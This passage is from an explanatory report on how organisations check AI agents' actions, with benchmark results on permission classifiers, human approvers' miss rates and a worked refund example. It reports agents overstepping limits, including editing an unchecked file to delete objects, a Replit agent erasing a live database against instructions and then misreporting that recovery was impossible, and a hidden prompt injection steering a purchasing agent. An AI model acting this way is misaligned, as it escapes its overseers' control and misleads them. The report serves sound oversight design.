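*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) focused on that harder kind of case. Its test, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling computing jobs and deleting old files. Some requests name the exact target, while others are as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The user's jobs and files are stored alongside other people's with similar names. An answer key lists what the agent may touch in each case.

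Claude Code attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of the 142 that went beyond what the answer key permitted, auto mode let 115 (81%) through. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions (20%).

Part of the problem was that 93 of the actions were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier never checks. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it often edited the file that listed the objects, which had the same effect. Of these 93 edits, 51 were out of bounds, and all 51 went through. A shop could make the same mistake by checking every refund its AI representative issues but not the vouchers.

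Besides the gap in coverage, the classifier also made errors on the 160 actions that did reach it. It missed 64 of the 91 bad ones (70%) and stopped 32% of the good ones.

### Why the results differ so much

The 17% and the 81% come from different kinds of cases, and Ji and colleagues say the two figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic collected its 52 cases from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues wrote requests specifically to put allowed and forbidden targets side by side, which probably happens much less often in daily work.

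The results also depend on the answer key, which Ji and colleagues describe as a mechanical application of what each request says. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later disputed this in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and on two competitors, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions, and 132 of these broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, some requests mention "the stale jobs" rather than "my stale jobs", but the answer key still forbids touching anyone else's.

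With the original requests, Claude Code's checker missed 54% of the out-of-scope actions it received, Qwen Code's missed 80% and Codex's missed 93%. The 54% is best compared with the earlier 70%, since neither includes unchecked file edits. It also varies between runs. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions three times, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

They then added one statement to each request specifying whose objects the agent could change, in which environment and for which part of the software. On the same recorded actions, miss rates fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% for Codex. False alarms also fell, to 3% or less for all three. Changing the threshold alone could not have lowered both. When the agents repeated the tasks with the statements included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

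Using a stronger model as the checker helped much less. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, declined to give any verdict in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

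Clear rules didn't prevent every miss. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and it approved 16 of them, usually because it judged the effect small or reversible. A shop's checker that worked the same way would approve small refunds to people who aren't entitled to them.

On this evidence, a principal gains more from writing down exactly what it permits than from using a better checker. This matters even more for a representative. Claude Code's classifier looks for permission in the user's messages, and the user is the principal. The shop's customer isn't the principal, so her request for a refund doesn't authorise one. The shop's checker needs the shop's own rules: refund only orders on this customer's account, only to the card that paid, and only within the return period or for a fault. It also needs the order record to check whose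 order it is. Yang and colleagues took their statements of what was permitted from the answer key, so the statements were complete. They did not test incomplete statements, which are what most organisations would write.

### How well agents follow company policy on their own

A guardrail has less to catch if the representative follows the rules. The best-known tests of this are the tau-bench family from Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents. An agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up and change records, but it must follow a written company policy. No separate checker reviews its changes before it makes them. The test then checks whether the records end up as the policy requires.

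On the older tests, set in an airline, a shop and a phone company, leading models routinely complete more than 80% of tasks at the first attempt, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. Older airline scores need some caution because 24 of the 50 original tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies, according to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*. On the tasks without known faults, the top-ranked agent in Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gets 83.1% right.

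A newer test, τ-Banking, is much harder. The test, from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), replaces the single policy with about 700 linked documents on accounts, cards, disputes and internal procedures. The average task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 steps. In March 2026 the best model completed 25.5% of tasks at the first attempt, and only about 40% even when given the right documents at the start. So the agents' main difficulty was applying the policies, as expected from the RuleTrek results on tax and procurement.

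Scores have doubled since then, but even the best agent still fails almost half the time. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent ranking, with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3.

An agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. Sierra ran each task four times with GPT-5.5, an earlier leader. The model completed 37.4% of tasks on the first attempt and 20.6% on all four. If every task were equally difficult and the attempts were independent, it would complete only about 2% on all four, so it must be far more reliable on some tasks than on others. An organisation can repeat its own tests and let the representative handle only the kinds of request it gets right every time.

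A guardrail that checks actions could stop some of the failures. Sierra found that many models did what the policy required and then did something the customer hadn't asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute in addition to replacing a card.

Other failures involve no forbidden action. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer service tasks in regulated fields, including banking, insurance and government benefits. It checked the final records, as tau-bench does, and whether the agent had followed the required procedure. For example, if a customer reports a mistake by phone and the bank wants written confirmation, US rules require the bank to tell her so and give her the address to send it to. The agents reached the right result in 69% of runs, but reached it and followed the whole procedure in only 13.8%.

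The models tested weren't the newest, and another model judged much of the procedure. That judge agreed with an expert on 88% of a sample of conversations and was slightly more lenient where they differed, so the judging probably doesn't explain the low score.

CXBench also enforces a limit in software, which lets the agent draft a dispute or a claim but not submit it. Separate software submits the draft only after the customer has confirmed the details and they match the draft. Yu and colleagues compared this with a version in which GPT-5.4 could submit drafts itself. Leaving aside the rules about submission, GPT-5.4 passed both checks in 20.8% of runs with the limit and 18.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The limit guaranteed that customers confirmed what the software submitted, but it had no measurable effect on whether the agent gave them the notices they were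 due.

A guardrail that only blocks can't add a notice the representative leaves out. If the shop has to tell customers about their legal rights when they report a fault, its software should insert the approved wording whenever the representative opens a fault claim.

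## How should an organisation decide what needs human approval?

People can judge cases that fixed limits can't settle, but each approval takes up an employee's time and makes a customer wait. A shop that requires approval for every action saves little by having a representative. It therefore has to decide which actions need approval, who approves them, what that person sees, what happens if nobody answers and how long an approval lasts.

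### Which actions should stop

Most guidance sorts actions by the damage they could do. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from an international meeting on AI safety, has a companion report on AI agents. In that report's principle on human oversight, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) accept that people can't approve every step of a long task. They recommend human decisions at defined points, chosen by an action's risk, its sensitivity and whether it can be reversed.

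*Authorization you build*, a set of slides for a University of Texas at Austin course, turns this into five tiers. The last column applies them to the invented shop.

| Kind of action | Default control | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Automatic, with a limited login | Looking up an order |
| Private and reversible | Automatic, with a record of changes | Drafting a reply that nobody has seen |
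| Shared and reversible | Automatic, but somebody gets a notice | Putting an order on hold |
| Consequential to outsiders | A person approves the exact action | Paying a refund |
| Irreversible or destructive | Two people approve, or one uses an emergency override | Deleting a customer's account |

The slides put sending emails in the fourth tier. That suits an agent that occasionally writes to students, but a representative writes to outsiders all day, so an employee would have to approve every answer. The shop could let the representative send routine information without approval and hold for approval any message that promises money, refuses a claim or asks a customer to give something up. Refusals need to be on that list because the shop's current rule stops only payments.

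Approval can also take forms other than a yes or no. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the approver edit a proposed action as well as approve or reject it. Without that option, an employee who sees a justified refund with the wrong amount has to either approve the mistake or reject the refund and make the customer start again.

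### Who approves, and what they see

In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh recommend that officials and politicians who use chatbots at work name one person to be responsible for what their organisation accepts from the chatbot, and another to check it. When several reviewers share a task and nobody is clearly responsible, each may assume that somebody else will catch any problems. They also warn that approvers who don't know the subject can only judge whether the chatbot's argument sounds convincing.

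Their advice also applies well to representatives. The shop should choose an approver who knows the returns policy and has the power to overrule the representative. If her manager judges her only by how many requests she clears in an hour, she has a strong reason not to use that power.

The approver also needs the facts, and the representative's summary may accidentally leave some out, like the broken zip. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks that use a harmless-looking summary to mislead the approver. The approval screen should therefore take the amount and recipient from the payment instruction and the purchase date from the order record, and show the customer's message in her own words.

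Helming and Marsh suggest testing for rubber-stamping by asking whether the approver can point to anything she checked or changed. They would send back work that lacks a short record of this. For small refunds, approvers would soon write the same stock phrase every time, so the shop might ask for the record only on large ones.

### One approval for one exact action

If an employee approves "sort out this customer's complaint", the representative still chooses the amount, the card and the wording. The approval means much more if it covers one payment of £120, to the card that paid for the coat, with one particular message, this afternoon. The UT Austin slides describe how to build such an approval:

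1. The representative prepares the whole action without carrying it out. It includes the conditions that must hold, for example that nobody has already sent a refund or a replacement.
2. Software calculates a digest of the request, a short code derived from its full text. Changing one character produces a different digest.
3. The employee approves. The software stores the digest with her identity, an expiry time 15 minutes later and a random number that it will accept only once.
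4. Just before paying, the software calculates the digest again and rechecks the conditions. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.
5. Afterwards it records what happened and compares that with the outside world, such as the payment company's own records.

If the representative changes £120 to £210 after the approval, the digests no longer match. The single-use number stops the same approval from being used for a second payment. Rechecking the conditions catches changes outside the request. Suppose the employee approves the refund at 2.05, and at 2.10 the customer phones a colleague and accepts a new coat instead. The request is unchanged, so its digest still matches, but the check for a replacement blocks the refund.

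The slides give the example of a coding agent on the Replit platform that erased a live company database in July 2025. The user had repeatedly told it to make no changes, but the software didn't enforce this, and no person saw the exact command before it ran. The agent then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. An organisation should therefore decide for itself which actions it can reverse, and shouldn't rely on the agent's account of what it did.

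Exactness matters even more when agents pass work to one another. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each handover loses 3% of what the principal intended, a chain of five loses about 14%. An approved goal can drift along the way, but if the approval covers an exact request, the last agent in the chain can check that request against its digest.

### When nobody answers

The UT Austin slides include a firm rule that an approver's absence never counts as permission. The action stays blocked, and the software sends a person the reason, the current facts and a new proposal. There can be an override for emergencies, with stronger identity checks, fuller records and a review afterwards.

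Blocking an action until an approver answers is usually harmless when an agent wants to change some software, but it is more likely to harm a customer who needs her money or a patient who needs a prescription. A representative therefore needs a deadline after which the request moves to a second approver. It should also tell the customer or patient that a person is deciding and when to expect an answer.

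Fifteen minutes also suits some systems better than others. The shop might allow a few hours, since its order records change slowly and the software rechecks them anyway. A shorter period gives the facts less time to change, but more approvals lapse and more employees have to look at the same case twice.

### When a review pays for itself

Darapaneni and colleagues offer a simple economic rule for choosing what to review. In its most basic form, an organisation should review an action if the expected harm from leaving it alone is greater than the cost of the review. This assumes that the reviewer notices every error. Allowing for errors she misses gives a more realistic rule, in which review pays when

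*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer notices if it is, *L* the loss from a wrong action, and *c* the cost of one review. The left side is the average loss that a review prevents, since a review prevents a loss only when the action is wrong and the reviewer notices.

Suppose 2% of the shop's refunds are wrong, each review costs £3 of an employee's time, and she notices half of the wrong ones. Review then saves money only if a wrong refund loses the shop more than 3 / (0.02 × 0.5), or £300. For example, if the shop reviews 1,000 refunds of £300 each, 20 are wrong and she catches 10 of them. This saves £3,000, the same amount the reviews cost.

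| Share of errors the reviewer notices | Review pays above a loss of |
|---|---|
| 100% | £150 |
| 50% | £300 |
| 13.6% | about £1,100 |

The reviewer notices only 13.6% of errors, so the shop should either stop reviewing refunds of a few hundred pounds or improve the reviews. A fuller approval screen might improve them. If it raised the cost of a review to £4 but lifted the share of errors she notices to 50%, the threshold would fall from about £1,100 to £400.

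The shop's actual rule, approval for every refund above £100, looks too strict by this measure. If the employee catches half the errors, reviewing a £100 refund is worthwhile only when at least 6% of such refunds are wrong. The shop can estimate *p* by having an expert recheck a sample of past cases. It can estimate *d* by adding refunds it knows are wrong to the employee's queue, with payment blocked, and counting how many she stops.

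### What the formula leaves out

**Wrongful rejections and delay.** A reviewer also rejects some valid refunds. If she rejects 5% of them, and each rejection costs the shop £40 in complaints and lost custom, the average cost of a review rises by 0.98 × 0.05 × £40, or £1.96. With *d* at 50%, this raises the threshold from £300 to £496. If the wait costs another £1 per refund, because customers write in to ask where their money is, the threshold rises to £596.

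The formula treats each action separately, but software can make the same mistake many times. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A supplier hides text on its web page telling the agent to ignore a rival's quotes, and the agent pays 20% over the market price on 40 orders before the monthly review. If each order is at the limit, the company overpays by about 8,300 rupees per order and about 333,000 rupees in total.

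They add this effect to their model. Let *a* be the share of actions that go ahead without review, *h* the expected harm from one such action and *β* how strongly errors spread. The average cost per action is then

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

When *β* is zero, the lowest-cost policy is to review either everything or nothing. When errors spread and expected harm *h* is below the review cost *c*, the lowest-cost share of actions to leave unreviewed is *a* = (*c* − *h*) / (2*βh*), or all of them if the formula gives more than 1. For example, if *β* is 1.5 and expected harm is 30% of the cost of a review, the lowest-cost policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed and reviews the other 22%, even though each review costs more than the expected harm of the action it checks. Darapaneni and colleagues stress that nobody has measured these quantities, so the model supports reviewing a sample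 of actions with expected harm below the review cost, but can't determine how large the sample should be.

Even a small sample can catch a repeated error. If the company reviewed one order in ten at random and the reviewer noticed half of the bad ones she saw, the chance of catching at least one of the 40 would be 87%. This assumes that her misses are independent, which they wouldn't be if she didn't know the market price and so missed every bad order.

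**Rare disasters.** Suppose an action could cause a loss of £10 million. If it goes wrong once in a million times and the reviewer notices half of the errors, a review is worth £5, which is more than it costs. If the error rate is one in ten million, the review is worth only 50p and no longer covers its cost. No test that a shop or hospital could afford would distinguish those two rates, so the formula can't show whether review is worthwhile. An organisation that couldn't survive the loss also can't count on savings elsewhere to make up for it. It makes more sense to require approval for such actions whatever the formula gives.

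**Harm to third parties.** When the representative wrongly refuses a £120 refund, the shop gains £120 at the customer's expense. A shop that counts only its own losses would therefore never review refusals. It can correct for this externality (a cost that falls on outsiders) by including the customer's loss in *L*. Even then, reviewing each refusal would cost £3 and prevent only £1.20 of loss on average, assuming the same 2% error rate and a reviewer who notices half the errors.

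Appeals work better here because customers often know that something is wrong. If 30% of the refusals that customers dispute are mistaken, reviewing a disputed one prevents 0.3 × 0.5 × £120, or £18, of loss. The shop can then afford to have a person review every dispute, provided the representative tells customers how to raise one. Appeals will still miss customers who accept a wrong answer because they don't know the rules.

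### Should the system decide when to ask?

Instead of sorting actions by impact, an organisation can have the representative ask for help when it is unsure. Microsoft, in a submission to the US government that Bengio and colleagues cite, recommends escalating actions that are either high-impact or uncertain. In the formula, impact corresponds to *L* and the system's confidence provides an estimate of *p* for the particular case, so both affect whether a review is worth its cost. If a review costs £3 and catches half the errors, a refund that the system rates as 90% likely to be right is worth reviewing only above £60, and one it rates as 99% likely to be right only above £600.

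This works only if the ratings are accurate. If 5% of the refunds in the 99% group are actually wrong, the threshold for that group should be £120, and the shop is paying refunds between £120 and £600 without a review that would be worth its cost. The shop can check the ratings against the outcomes of past cases, but it has to repeat the check when the model or the returns policy changes.

There is some evidence that agents ask for help at sensible times. Bengio and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's measurements of agents in real use, the agents checked in with people more often as tasks became more complex. However, these measurements don't show whether the agents checked in on the tasks that would otherwise have gone wrong.

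Other evidence is less encouraging. The models Majithia and colleagues tested rarely declined to answer, even though some of their answers were very bad. Yang and colleagues found that Codex's checker approved some actions it had rated as poorly authorised.

A representative's confidence is also likely to be misplaced in the cases where a reviewer would help most. When the search leaves out the exception for pierced jewellery, the model has no sign that its answer is incomplete. Similarly, the purchasing agent that believes the rival's quotes are unavailable has no reason to doubt its choice. On present evidence, a representative's uncertainty is a good reason to add a case to the queue, but there is little reason to remove a high-impact case because the representative is confident.

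### Spending permission signed in advance

Users can approve some actions in advance. This helps when someone wants an agent to buy concert tickets the second they go on sale, because waiting for the user to answer a prompt would delay the purchase, and the user may be asleep. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in 2025, lets the user approve a purchase beforehand by signing a digital document called a mandate.

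In Google's original design, a user who is present sees the final basket and signs a cart mandate, which covers those items at that price. This closely resembles the exact approval in the UT Austin slides. A user who won't be present instead signs an intent mandate, which lets the agent buy anything that meets set conditions, such as "two tickets, no more than £150 in total, before Friday". The card network and the bank receive a further mandate showing that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

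The user's device creates a cryptographic signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed and whether the text has changed since. The seller therefore doesn't have to take the agent's word that it is authorised to buy. If the user later disputes the purchase, both sides have a record of what she agreed to. But a valid signature doesn't ensure a good purchase, because the agent could buy two seats behind a pillar for £149 and still keep to the terms.

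With an intent mandate, the user approves limits instead of individual purchases. She reviews once and knows from the cap the most she can lose. For repeated purchases, this holds only if the cap applies to their total. The purchasing agent that overpaid 40 times had a limit on each order and never exceeded it.

Bengio and colleagues include the protocol among the emerging standards for agents that work across organisations. They consider these standards' effects on governance as important as the technical details.

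### What the rules demand

The law requires human involvement in some decisions, whatever the cost. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing a £120 refund is probably too minor to count, but a representative's refusal of a loan or a benefit claim could easily qualify. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. Under those two exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

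Read literally, Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, so any human involvement would take a decision outside it. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities close much of this gap by requiring the involvement of someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about credit scores, holding that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An organisation would therefore have a weak defence if its only human involvement was an employee clicking "approve" on 300 automated refusals a day.

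The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that human intervention could become a formality. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) later welcomed a draft compromise among the member states that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, but talks can't start until the European Parliament has agreed its own. The existing Article 22 applies until the institutions pass a new law.

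Article 14 of the EU's AI Act demands more of the people involved, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits. A chatbot that handles refunds for a shop would probably fall outside. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

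- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires two such people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, except in police and border work where the law considers this disproportionate. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action or set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

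These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards for implementing the requirements are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to an updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, so a company designing an approval screen now has no official standard for human oversight to follow.

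The oversight principle in the Singapore Consensus report is voluntary and deals mainly with when a person should decide. Developers should build agents that can pause and ask, and the organisations that use them should choose when they do. Those organisations can relax the requirements as an agent proves reliable, much as Utah's prescription pilot reduces review in stages. Bengio and colleagues recognise that people who see too many requests begin to approve them without looking. But the principle sets no standard for the approver's knowledge or authority, so an organisation that adopts it would do well to take those standards from Articles 14 and 26, even if its system isn't high-risk.

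## Do the people who approve actions catch the errors?

Whether an approval step is worthwhile depends on *d*, the chance that the approver notices a wrong action. The lowest value used earlier, 13.6%, comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. In studies of other people checking other kinds of work, the figure ranges from about 20% to 65%.

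### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. As they worked, an agent kept asking for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

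Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode's classifier blocked it in 937 of the same 1,053 cases (89%). Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

With so many testers, chance alone can't explain a gap this large, but the experiment has other limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command couldn't harm them. A developer whose own customer database is at risk probably reads more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know they're being evaluated, so there may also be a bias in the opposite direction.

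Fatigue may well explain the fall from 17% to 5%. But the later group may also have contained more careless people to begin with, because testers who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Knowing how Anthropic chose the moment for the dangerous command would help to separate the two explanations, but Anthropic doesn't report this.

The experiment also measured only misses. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without a false alarm rate for the same sessions. In Anthropic's earlier test on its employees' work, the false alarm rate was 0.4%, so the classifier probably does not block too many harmless commands. However, that test used an older version and a different set of commands.

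Finally, Anthropic tested its own product on one type of task, and the result supported a decision it announced on the same page. Clearly dangerous commands are also the sort of case a classifier handles well. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode missed most of the bad actions in their test, where the danger depended on whose files the agent was deleting. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted in a blog post that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is the better option, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

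### What users do with real prompts

Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. The rate alone doesn't prove this, because most prompts are harmless. If one prompt in a hundred deserved a refusal, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't accept everything. But a plan is easier to object to than a command, since a user may reject a reasonable plan because she prefers another way to do the job.

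Users' settings are more telling, because they show that many people have chosen in advance not to review commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval prompts switched off entirely. By June 2026, nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule to let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

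Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they reviewed their agents' code and approved their actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Care in reviewing code evidently doesn't carry over to approving actions, even though a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

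Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. In the survey, 70% of them said they often did so, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much and how long people had used agents. Some other difference between the two groups probably explains it, since hearing about problems is unlikely to make people careless. Still, the result gives organisations little reason to expect an awareness course to stop rubber-stamping. The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample wasn't representative.

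### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

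Users chose their own mode, so the comparison is not controlled. People who keep manual approval may do so because they work on riskier systems, and people who choose auto mode may give clearer instructions.

Comparing only flagged sessions can also make equally safe modes look different. If each mode produced 24 seriously harmful sessions out of the same total, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions, many for trivial reasons, and only 381 manual ones, the harmful shares would be 2.4% and 6.3%. Anthropic published the percentages without the session counts, so nobody outside the company can rule this out. The figures are consistent with the experiment, but they support it less than they seem to.

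### Why approvers miss errors

**Errors are rare.** If 20 of the shop's 1,000 monthly refunds are wrong, an employee who approves all of them unread makes the right decision 98% of the time. Her daily experience gives her no reason to slow down, and a manager who looks only at her accuracy can't tell her apart from a careful colleague.

People do better when bad cases are common, as they were in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Members of the public who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

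They may have done so much better than Anthropic's testers for reasons other than the number of bad actions. The session was short, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Also, not every approval was clearly a mistake, since 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the share blocked rises to 68%. Even so, about a third let the assistant read private messages that had nothing to do with the task.

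**Automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, occurs even when the machine is often wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

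Time pressure may matter less than expected. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI advice. They replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth under pressure. The 7% is not comparable with the radiologists' figures because the 560 assessments include all the cases in which the advice was right.

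Even an attentive approver can lack the information needed to catch an error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed the user a command but not what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The shop's employee has the same problem when the summary omits the holiday rule.

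In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". A machine takes over the ordinary cases and leaves people the difficult ones, but people learn to handle difficult cases by practising on ordinary ones. If the shop's representative settles 95% of returns, a new employee will have to judge disputes over zips without having processed a few hundred simple refunds first.

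### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and go further, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anybody can read them, so the user starts to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that the agent will follow its plan. Each shortcut removes an occasion to think, and over time the user becomes less able to do that thinking when it matters.

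They also describe how the problem can make itself worse. Developers train and evaluate many systems partly on whether users approve of the result. A tired approver accepts anything that reads smoothly. If the developer counts her approvals as successes, training will favour smooth, confident summaries, which are even easier to approve without thought. The shop would run this risk if its supplier tuned the refund summaries to the wording employees accepted fastest.

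There is good evidence of automation bias, and Anthropic's testers did worse after many prompts. But a decline within one session is a matter of attention, which a night's sleep may restore, and it doesn't show that people are losing skills. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for skill loss mainly on studies of other kinds of AI use, such as essay writing, and on developers' self-reports. Nobody has yet followed a group of approvers for a year and measured whether they got worse at the job. The feedback loop is plausible, but researchers haven't observed it in a deployed system.

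Their remedies fall into six groups:

- **Friction at important moments.** The approver records her own decision before she sees the system's, or answers a question such as what evidence would change her mind.
- **Fewer and better decisions.** The agent works within set limits, software checks whatever needs no judgment, and the approver reviews related actions together.
- **Monitoring the reviewers.** The organisation tracks whether review times shrink while approvals stay constant, and plants known errors to see whether anybody catches them.
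- **Training.** Reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and learn which errors to expect.
- **Breaks and rotation.**
- **Job design.** The reviewer has the expertise, gains nothing from saying yes, and has no quota to meet.

Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that a manager could use the data to judge employees' performance. Reviewers who know what is being measured can also learn to meet the standard, for instance by leaving each case open for a minute before clicking.

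One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way. They partly accept a second objection, that better explanations and logs would solve the problem, but point out that people seldom read explanations closely and that no interface can prevent the fatigue of a long shift.

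### Replace routine approval or redesign it?

Anthropic deals with inattentive approvers by having the classifier review routine actions, so that people handle only the exceptions. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to redesign approvers' jobs so that they can do them properly.

The two positions overlap. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks for properties that need no judgment, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Hardly anybody defends asking a person to approve every command. The main disagreement is over how approvers will change once the routine prompts disappear. If constant prompts make approvers less attentive, removing the prompts will help. But approvers may need routine cases to stay in practice, and then removing those cases will leave them less prepared for the few that remain, as Bainbridge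 warned. Both effects can occur at once, and if they do, a shop that automates its small refunds should also have its approvers settle some returns unaided each week.

People and classifiers seem to be good at different things. The developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they wanted (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky command. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three experiments that a team of AI agents ran with one human. The human detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors, but the errors they caught often required scientific judgment or a look at the plotted results, while the agents found faults in code and logs.

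People had little chance to use this advantage in Anthropic's experiment, because testers working on someone else's project have no strong view of what the agent should be doing. The experiment therefore supports using a classifier to catch obviously dangerous commands, but it doesn't show whether people or classifiers are better at judging whether an action is what the principal wanted.

Willison prefers a third option, which is to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm. For the shop, that means the restricted login and the fixed payment limits, which work no matter how tired the approver is.

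### Experiments with redesigned review

Redesigning the approver's task has turned out to be hard. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user and records its steps with screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and used the existing screen to supervise it. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The agent often failed to find the child's price and estimated it instead. Only half of the participants affected noticed.

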